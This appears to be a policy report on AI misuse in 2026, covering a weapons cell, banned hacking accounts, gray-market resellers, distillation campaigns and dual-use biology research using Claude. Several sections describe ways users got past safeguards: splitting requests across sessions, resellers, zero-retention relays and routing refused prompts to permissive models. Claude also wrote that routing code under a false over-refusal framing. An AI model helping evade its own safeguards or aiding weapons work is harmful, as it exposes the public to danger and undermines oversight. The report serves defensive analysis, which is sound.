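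### The weapons cell in Yemen (GTG-87001)

Anthropic reports that a group in northern Yemen used Claude to help develop weapons in three programs: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The group already had hardware and expertise, and used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

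Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The members hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so no single session revealed the whole project. Brown and colleagues had found in experiments that requests split up this way are hard to recognize. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building surveillance tools, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller tasks.

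The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket while it still had access to Claude. The test apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they put a working weapon into service.

The failure suggests Claude's help was not enough to make the rocket work, but the launch also shows how far a weapons program could get before Anthropic stopped it. Anthropic's investigators found the group while looking for weapons development, but it does not say how long the group had been active by then.

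Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with government and industry partners. But the group had already built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude, so it could continue at least part of its work. Anthropic has since introduced new classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases cannot show what malicious users usually do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. Of the hacking accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned that year, the researchers included only some, chosen because there was enough detail about what the users had done.

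The researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' methods. Most users wanted help preparing an attack, and few used Claude to move around inside a victim's network.

| What the user did with Claude's help | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Develop malicious software | 67% |
| Disguise files or code | 65% |
| Collect data from a victim's computer | 56% |
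| Weaken security software | 55% |
| Move between computers in a victim's network | 6.5% |

Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the user did or could have done. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second.

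Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. If investigators got better at catching serious attackers, those attackers would make up more of the sample even if they had not become more common. More capable models could also raise the scores of users who had not changed, because the score includes the model's contribution.

Users' requests did shift somewhat. Requests to develop attack tools fell by 12 percent, while requests to list the user accounts on a system, a step intruders take after getting in, rose by 8.9 percent. This is consistent with more people using Claude during live attacks, but changes in detection could also have affected the figures.

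The researchers chose accounts with detailed records, which probably belonged to the more active users, so the 56 percent figure may be too high for banned hackers in general. The sample also excludes hackers whom Anthropic never caught. Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing, but a sample chosen for its detailed records cannot establish that.

The study is more useful for deciding which users deserve attention. The 54 accounts that moved between computers in a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its software let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little supervision. A detector that only counted suspicious techniques would have ranked the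 most dangerous group in the sample alongside much less dangerous ones.

### How much the reports prove

Anthropic says its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found. Selecting such cases probably makes malicious users look more skilled than they usually are. It also makes the investigators look more effective than they are, because every case ends with a ban.

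Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic had given no overall figures for the scale of misuse it detects. Such figures would still leave out the users it missed.

Time to detection would be a useful substitute, since a company can measure it for every case it catches, but companies rarely publish it. Anthropic gives dates for a few of its cases. Some Russian freelancers began work on an armed drone swarm in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had banned them by the end of August, so they had at most three and a half months. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked political parties and media organizations for a month using only stolen keys, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. In both cases, the users did serious work before Anthropic acted.

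Estimates of harm often depend on what the criminals wrote. OpenAI read messages suggesting that a Cambodian romance scam was earning thousands of dollars a day, but could not verify this. Some cases have outside evidence, such as the FBI's own warning about another Cambodian operation, in which scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money for fraud victims. Anthropic's 2026 report also includes indicators of compromise for several cases, which addresses one of the complaints about GTG-1002.

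Despite these gaps, the reports show that trust-and-safety teams can catch state hackers. The 2024 cases left open whether a company could do this without being told whom to look for. GTG-1002 is better evidence that it can, because Anthropic says the group's own activity triggered detection. Anthropic's investigators also found several weapons projects, and they mention no tip.

But all four of these operations used Claude heavily. GTG-1002 made thousands of requests at its peak, the Russian group used AI at every stage, the ShinyHunters affiliates handed whole intrusions to AI agents, and the Yemeni group ran several copies of Claude at once. Their success rates against the monitors are therefore weak evidence of how someone would fare who needs only a few answers and asks for them carefully.

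The most encouraging result is that Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The hackers in its report used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Strong safeguards on Fable and Mythos may be part of the reason. Employees of one Chinese AI company gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

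The result covers a short period, though. By the end of August, Fable 5 had been open to the public for only a little over two months, not counting its suspension in June, and Mythos 5 had never been. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, and a hacker skilled enough to get past Fable's classifiers might be harder to notice afterward.

A company that publishes a report on a sophisticated attacker can make its model and investigators look impressive, but it also reveals that its product helped spies and thieves. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, pointed out that the public knew about the September cases only because Anthropic had investigated them. He warned, in a post that Martin quotes, that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone rewards them for it or requires it.

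## What happens after a ban

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case described in its September 2026 report, often by banning accounts. But a banned user may open another account under a different name, or take the same project to another company's model. A ban achieves more when those alternatives are difficult or work poorly.

### What the ban counts measure

Anthropic's earliest published count covers the second half of 2024, when it banned 1.1 million accounts. The number of bans fell over the next six months and then rose steeply.

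| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The four totals may not be comparable. Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy as grounds for a ban with the first two, but added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries with the third. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that Anthropic had tightened the country rules in September 2025, cutting off any organization more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries such as China, wherever it operated. The totals do not show how much stricter rules, automated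 fake sign-ups and growth in Claude's use each contributed to the later jump.

Ban totals also count accounts instead of people, so a reseller with 5,000 banned accounts raises the total far more than a weapons cell with three. Anthropic does break down its child-safety reports. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new abuse images. Outsiders would learn far more from a similar breakdown of bans by reason than from the total.

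The share of appeals that Anthropic granted roughly tripled between late 2025 and early 2026. Banned users appealed 3.6 percent of bans in the first period and 3.5 percent in the second, but Anthropic went from reversing about one ban in 850 to one in 270. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more lenient on appeal.

If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in early 2026. That estimate is likely much too high, since someone with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban.

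Comparable totals from other AI companies are hard to find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to the American child-safety clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, about eight times Anthropic's number. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes disabling the accounts of particular groups. Neither source shows whether Anthropic bans more or fewer of its users than its competitors do.

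### Buying a way back in

Some banned users register again. The attacker in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first. Anthropic found that a platform for virologists had regained access to Claude within days of a ban in May 2026.

Others go through a proxy reseller, a service that sells access to a model through accounts held under other or false identities. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but many developers there use it through these services, which they call transfer stations. The customer's software sends each request to the reseller's server, which forwards it to Anthropic from one of the reseller's accounts and passes the answer back. Anthropic sees the reseller's account and location instead of the customer's.

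Qian describes a chain of small businesses behind this trade. Some register accounts in bulk, and others sell foreign phone numbers, payment services or identities. The reseller rotates through the accounts before Anthropic flags them. Few participants run more than one or two links of the chain. When Anthropic bans a reseller's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and a new reseller can be running within hours.

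Resellers often charge about a tenth of Anthropic's official price, so a user who turns to one after a ban may pay less than before. The resellers collect free trial credits, divide one flat-rate subscription among several customers, or use stolen credit cards. Some Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from selling customers' conversations as training data.

*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarizes Qian's findings for AI developers, cautions that they come largely from interviews and circumstantial evidence. Anthropic's September report later supported one of those findings when it found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors got them from intermediaries that had logged their users' traffic.

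*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured part of the market for unofficial AI access by searching the code published with academic papers. It found 17 services, which 187 papers had used. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them. Eleven services used the same family of free software, so starting one takes little technical work. Four services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

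Customers often did not get the model they had paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the services by sending chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models, and eleven failed this comparison. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers.

A reseller that passes off a weak model as a strong one is a real obstacle for an amateur, who might follow the weak model's bad advice. A more careful group could test each reseller with questions whose answers it already knows.

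Resellers also make account-level monitoring harder. One account may carry requests from many strangers, so a dangerous customer's questions are mixed in with other people's programming work. The reseller may also spread that customer's questions over dozens of accounts, so no single account's history contains the whole project. Brown and colleagues' system for linking related requests could reconnect some of them, but its advantage shrank when harmless traffic greatly outnumbered harmful traffic.

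Mass registration leaves traces. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes an AI video company that offered free trials and received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month from 251 internet addresses, or over 400 per address. Many of the attempts used disposable email services.

### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

The best evidence on what happens after bans comes from distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers, including Anthropic, often distill their own models, but Anthropic objects to competitors covertly distilling Claude against its terms. These covert campaigns need enormous numbers of answers, so they repeatedly run into bans and have to recover.

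In its first disclosure, in February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax (Fortune, 2026). In a letter dated June 10, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Its September report added Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
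| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 |

A well-funded user can recover quickly from a ban, as Alibaba did during its campaign. Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appeared to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account.

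Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The June letter included only 28.8 million, from an overlapping period, so it left out at least 122 million. Either the campaign grew enormously after Anthropic identified it, or Anthropic missed much of it at first, or both.

Moonshot's traffic looked much more ordinary. Its 5,380 accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day each, and most appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was forwarding its Kimi customers' questions to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek also forwarded some customers' requests.

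So people could use Claude without knowing it. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, gave what seemed to be Kimi surveillance footage of one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The request reached Claude through one of Moonshot's fake accounts. Banning that account would not have taken any access away from the user, who never had a Claude account.

A company can also copy Claude without sending it any requests. SenseTime did some of its copying this way, by buying other people's conversations. MiniMax went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the reseller exists to collect training data.

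Anthropic responds by tracing suspicious accounts to an organization so that it can ban them together. It has also trained classifiers to recognize copying. Google says it caught one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts in real time, before the users got the detailed reasoning they wanted from Gemini.

A company can also act against copying without banning anyone. In a September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Google already has defenses that can make a copied model perform worse. Copiers who don't realize the company has detected them have no reason to buy new accounts.

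### The dispute over the evidence

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek did not answer a request for comment sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter.

China's Commerce Ministry called the American agencies' allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Other critics have called Anthropic hypocritical, since AI developers train their own models on copyrighted work, or suspect that it wants tighter rules for its Chinese competitors.

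The claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model are especially disputed. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no good evidence of distillation and some credited the model's technical innovations. In September, the American agencies said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Moonshot probably could not have built most of Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers, though it could have used them in the last stage of training. Fable 5 was available for about three days in June and began returning on July 1. Moonshot was promoting Kimi K3 at a Shanghai conference by July 17, so it had had less than three weeks of public access to Fable 5. The agencies also list several older Claude models that Moonshot copied, and those had been available for much longer.

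The account numbers are more relevant to how well bans work than the question of whether distillation is theft, but they come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check. The American agencies also describe software that automatically switches to another route when a company blocks one, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the companies.

### What a replacement account costs

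A simple model shows who can afford to keep coming back:

cost of accounts = (requests needed ÷ requests per account before a ban) × price of one account

Account prices vary widely. Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, reports that phone verification for a fake social media account can cost as little as 8 cents. The University of Cambridge researchers who collected these prices found higher ones in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. Identities that pass stricter checks cost even more. Qian's nearest comparison is Worldcoin, which registers people by scanning their eyes. Scans sold for under $30 on a black market.

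Suppose a replacement account costs $30 and Anthropic bans each account after 1,000 requests, which is close to Alibaba's average per account in the June letter. The table compares Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with a weapons project that needs 5,000, and shows the effect of faster bans.

| Requests per account before a ban | Copying a model (151 million requests) | Weapons project (5,000 requests) |
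|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 151,000 accounts, $4.5 million | 5 accounts, $150 |
| 100 | 1.5 million accounts, $45 million | 50 accounts, $1,500 |
| 10 | 15 million accounts, $453 million | 500 accounts, $15,000 |

Faster bans could make copying very expensive, but almost any organized group could still afford the weapons project, even if it lost each account after ten requests. To raise the project's cost to $1 million at that rate of bans, Anthropic would have to make each new account cost $2,000, which would also drive away most honest customers.

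These figures are only illustrative. The averages in the earlier table show how much each account was used, which may differ from how much it could have been used before a ban. Some accounts may not have been banned, and others may have served several customers. The model also leaves out the price of the AI service, which would add far more to the cost of copying than to that of a small project.

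The model probably overstates the cost for a careful attacker. Copying attracts attention because few individuals produce the volume of traffic it requires. An attacker who sends five thousand messages over several months averages a few dozen a day, which is normal for a busy programmer. If none of them triggers a classifier, the attacker may never lose the first account. An attacker who goes through a reseller does not buy accounts at all, because the reseller replaces them and spreads the cost over all its customers.

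In other ways, the model understates the difficulty. It treats each ban as a separate event, but a company that links accounts through a shared payment card or device can ban all of them at once. Buying a new account also won't get dangerous questions answered if a classifier blocks them as it did on the old one. Someone who keeps losing accounts also loses time finding new ones and explaining the project to the AI again.

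For someone planning mass murder, the risk of exposure is likely to matter more than the price of new accounts. Suppose that opening and using each account carries an independent 2 percent chance of revealing who the person is. The overall risk is then about 10 percent with five accounts and about 64 percent with 50. Frequent bans could therefore deter or expose a small group even if it could easily afford new accounts.

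Resellers weaken this deterrent too, because the provider sees the reseller's identity and not the customer's. But the customer has to trust a stranger who may keep and sell every message, and Qian reports that some developers warn of blackmail. A state could set up its own network instead, as MiniMax did, and its staff would have little to fear from the American police.

### Moving to another model

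A ban by one company does not affect a user's access to other companies' models. It therefore protects only against misuse that the company's model can help with and the best remaining alternative cannot. If another model is just as capable and easier to jailbreak, the user loses little more than the time it takes to switch.

AISI found in its tests that safeguards vary widely between companies, and users have noticed. Zhipu employees gave up on Fable 5 for models with weaker safeguards. The developer of the virologists' platform automated the switch, so that prompts Claude would refuse went to a more permissive competitor. One of the developer's tests failed if such a prompt still reached Claude.

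Criminals also have fewer independent alternatives than some sellers claim. Google found that Xanthorox, a service sold to hackers as an independent model, actually relied on jailbroken commercial models. If the companies behind those models found and closed such a service's accounts, its customers would lose access, at least until the seller got new ones.

A banned user can still run open-weight models, which need no account and which the developer cannot take back once people have downloaded them. The user can also leave out any separate classifier and retrain the model to stop refusing. The influence operation that OpenAI discovered through its status reports and the surveillance agency in Mali were both already running AI models on their own computers.

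The strongest of these models, however, are hard to run at home. Radio Seoul's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight model ever released, and a model that size needs far more computing power than an ordinary person owns. A small group would probably have to rent computing power or use a hosting company. A hosting company could choose to check its customers and scan their requests, but the group can look for one that doesn't. A government or a large criminal organization could buy the hardware.

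### When a copy loses the original's safeguards

Companies that keep returning to Claude under false identities after a ban can use its answers to improve other models. Other people, including users banned from Claude, can then use those models without Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers run on its own systems, so a model trained on Claude's answers has only the safeguards its developer adds.

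Anthropic reports that in its experiments, distillation from a leading model could help another model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those fields. Its explanation is that the other model learns to reason better in general, which helps with almost every task.

The claim is plausible, but Anthropic published no measurements with it, and the company benefits if governments treat distillation as a security threat. General reasoning also cannot supply every fact or practical skill that a weapons project needs. Outside researchers could measure how much ability carries over by testing a model's biological abilities before and after it trains on Claude's programming answers.

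The companies' own behavior suggests that copies are not yet full substitutes for Claude. Many Chinese developers buy Claude from resellers even though they can use strong domestic models. If Anthropic is right, even Moonshot sent some of its customers' requests to Claude, mostly to the powerful Opus models. These users must still get worse results when they lose access to Claude. But most of them want help with software, and a model that disappoints a professional programmer may still be good enough for part of a weapons project.

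### What a delay is worth

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. The overall gap is a poor guide to any particular danger, because a model can be close behind in programming and much further behind in laboratory biology. The gap in biology matters most for the risk of a pandemic, and ordinary rankings of AI models do not measure it.

Supporters of closed models argue that even a short delay is valuable because defenders can use it. The case is strongest in computer security. The organizations with access to Claude Mythos 5, for example, could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. If an equally capable open-weight model appears six months later, a company that needs one month to repair its software will have finished five months earlier, but anyone who has not installed the repairs when that model appears will still be exposed.

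Six months is much less useful against a new pathogen. A vaccine that takes a year to develop and manufacture would arrive six months too late, and factories, stockpiles and better ventilation take even longer. Defenders can start before anyone releases a dangerous model, but then they have to prepare without knowing the details of the attack.

The delay also lets companies learn what malicious users want, because some of those users will keep trying to use closed models as long as they are better, and investigators can see what they attempt. Anthropic argues that seeing dangerous research early gives governments time to act. That advantage fades once open-weight models are good enough for the same work, because the most cautious users can then switch to models that nobody monitors.

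The American agencies say distillation lets Chinese companies develop models significantly faster and for less money. Banning accounts used for distillation barely affects a small weapons project directly. But if bans make distillation slow and expensive enough, they could help prevent catastrophic misuse by delaying when that project can download a model that gives it the same help. Anthropic has not observed any attempt to distill Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public.

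## Biological research cases and the move to verified access

Investigators can usually tell from a hacker's conversations that the user is attacking someone, but even all of a biologist's conversations may not show whether the user intends harm. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published evidence of this kind. In all five cases, people had bypassed Anthropic's block on access from countries where it does not offer Claude.

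### The chikungunya platform

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks or months and has no licensed treatment. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, and this project concerned how well the virus spreads and escapes the immune system. Such research can help vaccine developers but can also make a virus more dangerous. Because chikungunya already circulates, a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak.

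The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, as Anthropic had designed it to do. Investigators still looked further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

The investigation led to an AI platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform sent its traffic through American infrastructure to hide where its users were. It also used a service with zero data retention, which kept the content of users' conversations out of Anthropic's records.

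The platform's developers were less careful. They used Claude for their own work through resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention service, and they mentioned academic customers who were sensitive to the classifier's blocks. Anthropic probably learned much of what it knows about the platform from those accounts. It notes that the blocked grant request would normally have gone through the platform, which suggests that investigators got their first lead only because someone had not used it.

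Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform on ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its customers kept reaching Claude through zero-retention services.

The operator also got around the blocks by sending biology questions to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. That description was plausible, since Anthropic says its biology safeguards block a lot of harmless work.

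The virus research also continued. After the ban, Claude helped edit materials from the chikungunya project, and Anthropic infers from them that the researchers had moved beyond a proposal. The materials described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains, which may be why Claude helped with them after the classifier had blocked the application.

As far as Anthropic's account shows, Claude only did editing for the virus project. Anthropic could not see what the competitor's model contributed. The ban removed some of the operator's accounts and delayed the operator by a few days. Its most useful result may have been what Anthropic learned by watching the operator recover.

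### The avian influenza researcher

Anthropic also found in May that a researcher was using Claude to plan experiments on highly pathogenic bird flu. These viruses have killed about half of people with confirmed infections, but they do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher was studying how they adapt to mammals and cause severe disease outside the respiratory tract. This knowledge could help health agencies recognize a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create one. The experiments could also lead to a laboratory accident.

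The researcher connected through a rented server in the United States and signed up with a privacy-focused email service and an automatically generated username. Over several weeks, they exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The research had a credible institutional setting, and descriptions of the data suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic judges that the plan was at a very early stage.

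Claude helped plan studies, prioritize experiments, analyze data and edit the text. The help came only from Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of research. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited, mostly clerical, and much less than a stronger model would have given.

This is good evidence that classifiers can limit how much help a skilled user gets, even before anyone identifies them. But the estimate is Anthropic's own, and "clerical" is an odd word for help with designing studies. The researcher also worked for weeks before the ban. Anthropic had judged its older models unable to give experts meaningful help with dangerous research, so it had aimed their safeguards mainly at novices seeking known weapons.

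That arrangement becomes riskier as models improve. The researcher switched to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, and the weakest model on sale will keep getting better as older ones are retired. If a future budget model matches what Fable 5 can do in biology today, restricting a researcher to it will no longer limit the help they get by much. Anthropic would then need to give its cheapest models the strong safeguards too.

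### Three cases the classifier allowed

The other three projects met little resistance. One concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for a reseller's customer, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The applicants worked at a state-associated laboratory and planned to use live viruses. The classifier did not block the request because they wanted to learn how to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

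Opus 5 is also Fable 5's fallback for biology, so a user whose request the classifier blocks can still get help from a model that plans experiments.

In the fourth case, a researcher in a state-supported program used Claude to catalog molecules from animal venoms and to build software that optimized them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, and venom is a reasonable place to look for them. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug developed from components of snake venom. But the catalog also included molecules that could cause paralysis. In the fifth case, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national program and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

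Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from building known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so the classifier mostly allowed this work on new molecules. Anthropic banned the two researchers in May for breaking its rules on supported countries. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken those rules, and Anthropic does not say whether it would have banned that person.

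### What nobody knows about the scientists' intent

Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries. It describes them as working scientists and does not claim that any of them meant harm. The company sees the cases as evidence that institutions tied to adversarial states routinely evade its controls to use Claude for dual-use research, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

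In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Anthropic's Jacob Klein on the chikungunya project: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Two outside experts who reviewed the findings before publication were less cautious. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw evidence of bad actors trying to improve their odds of building dangerous pathogens. They may be right, but the published facts don't establish either claim.

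Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat program employed thousands of people to develop biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An honest answer from them about the purpose of their work would have been misleading.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic does not say how many.

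A few specialists could examine 35 projects closely, but no team could do that for the 1.2 million users flagged in the earlier illustrative example. Starting with particular institutions is a version of the staged screening that Taipale recommended for finding terrorists. But it misses scientists who conceal where they work and those whose conversations the company does not keep.

Anthropic concluded from the five cases that classifiers alone cannot prevent misuse of advanced biological capabilities. A vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may ask the same question, and its wording does not reveal the purpose. Refusing to answer delays the vaccine researcher's work, but answering may help someone develop a weapon. The company therefore argues that it can safely offer the most advanced of these capabilities only through trusted access, which limits them to users whose identity and purpose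 it has checked.

The argument is persuasive about classifiers, but trusted access still requires a reviewer to judge intent. The reviewer can at least look at documents, contact an employer and ask questions. Anthropic also had a business reason to reach this conclusion. Two weeks before it published the cases, it announced that it was working with the US government to set up an access program for biologists.

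### How verified access works

The simplest check establishes who someone is. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells applicants to have an original government photo ID, such as a passport, and a phone with a camera in case they have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital IDs or employee badges. An organization must also provide its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. TechRadar reported that the plan worried some users, who did not know what would happen to their data.

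Checking a passport does not show what someone plans to do with a model, so programs for sensitive work also examine the applicant's employer and project. Anthropic began with computer security, offering Mythos 5 to selected defenders, and has since opened applications more widely. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, introduced in October 2026.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
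|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Applicants must provide more evidence for more dangerous work. A small firm that wants Red Team Access needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or redacted document. It must also attest that it does background checks and controls its employees' devices. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Some requests are off limits in all three tiers, including help with extortion or destroying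 data on a large scale.

The lowest tier is easier to enter. Anthropic aims to decide within two days and accepts the organization's word about some of its security measures. That may be reasonable for defensive work, but a reviewer has little time to expose a well-prepared impostor.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program follows the same approach. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable 5.1, where research biology requests go to an Opus model instead. Verified scientists get Mythos 5.1, which can help with professional research while its other safeguards stay on. At release, only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1.

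OpenAI built a separate model for biologists, GPT-Rosalind. It first offered the model in April to qualified business customers in the United States, then opened it in September to eligible organizations worldwide, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users. The person who applies also completes a government ID check, according to OpenAI's application form.

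A second program gives vetted organizations access to OpenAI's general models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. On the form, the institution confirms that employees can report misconduct, that it reviews who has access, and that a named person watches for insider threats. The institution must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. Most customers agree to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone misuses their access, which gives them a financial reason to supervise their staff.

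Verified access can help defenders as well as restrict attackers. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) describes an OpenAI program that sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers working on pandemic preparedness.

The protection these programs give depends partly on how far the restricted model is ahead of other models. At its launch, GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in one test of research skills. Those were ordinary research tasks, so the result does not measure how much either model would help with a weapon. But it suggests that the gap was modest in some areas, and that the safeguards on the general model mattered at least as much as the restrictions on the specialized one.

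Specialized software poses a similar problem. Biologists use many computational tools besides chatbots, and anyone can download many of these tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry group, warns that general AI systems can help people choose and operate them. These systems may also become able to approximate some functions of restricted tools. So even if an AI company checks its biology customers carefully, others could still combine a general model with free software.

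Verification makes monitoring easier because it shrinks the group to watch. Suppose a program has 20,000 verified scientists and its detector wrongly flags 1 percent of them. The company then has 200 people to ask about, and it knows where they work. On a service with 1.2 billion users, the same error rate would produce 12 million false positives. The real advantage would be smaller, since detectors wrongly flag virologists far more often than most people. A group planning an attack also has more reason than the average person to apply for verified access.

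Investigators can also compare a customer's conversations with its application. OpenAI allows customers to use the biology program only for the activities in their approved application. If a laboratory that applied to develop diagnostic tests starts asking how to make a virus spread more easily, a reviewer can see the mismatch without guessing what the scientist normally does.

### The blind spot left by zero data retention

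That comparison requires a record of the conversations. Under zero data retention, software can still check each request when it arrives, but the company then discards the text. An attacker can send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one works, and the company has no record to connect the attempts.

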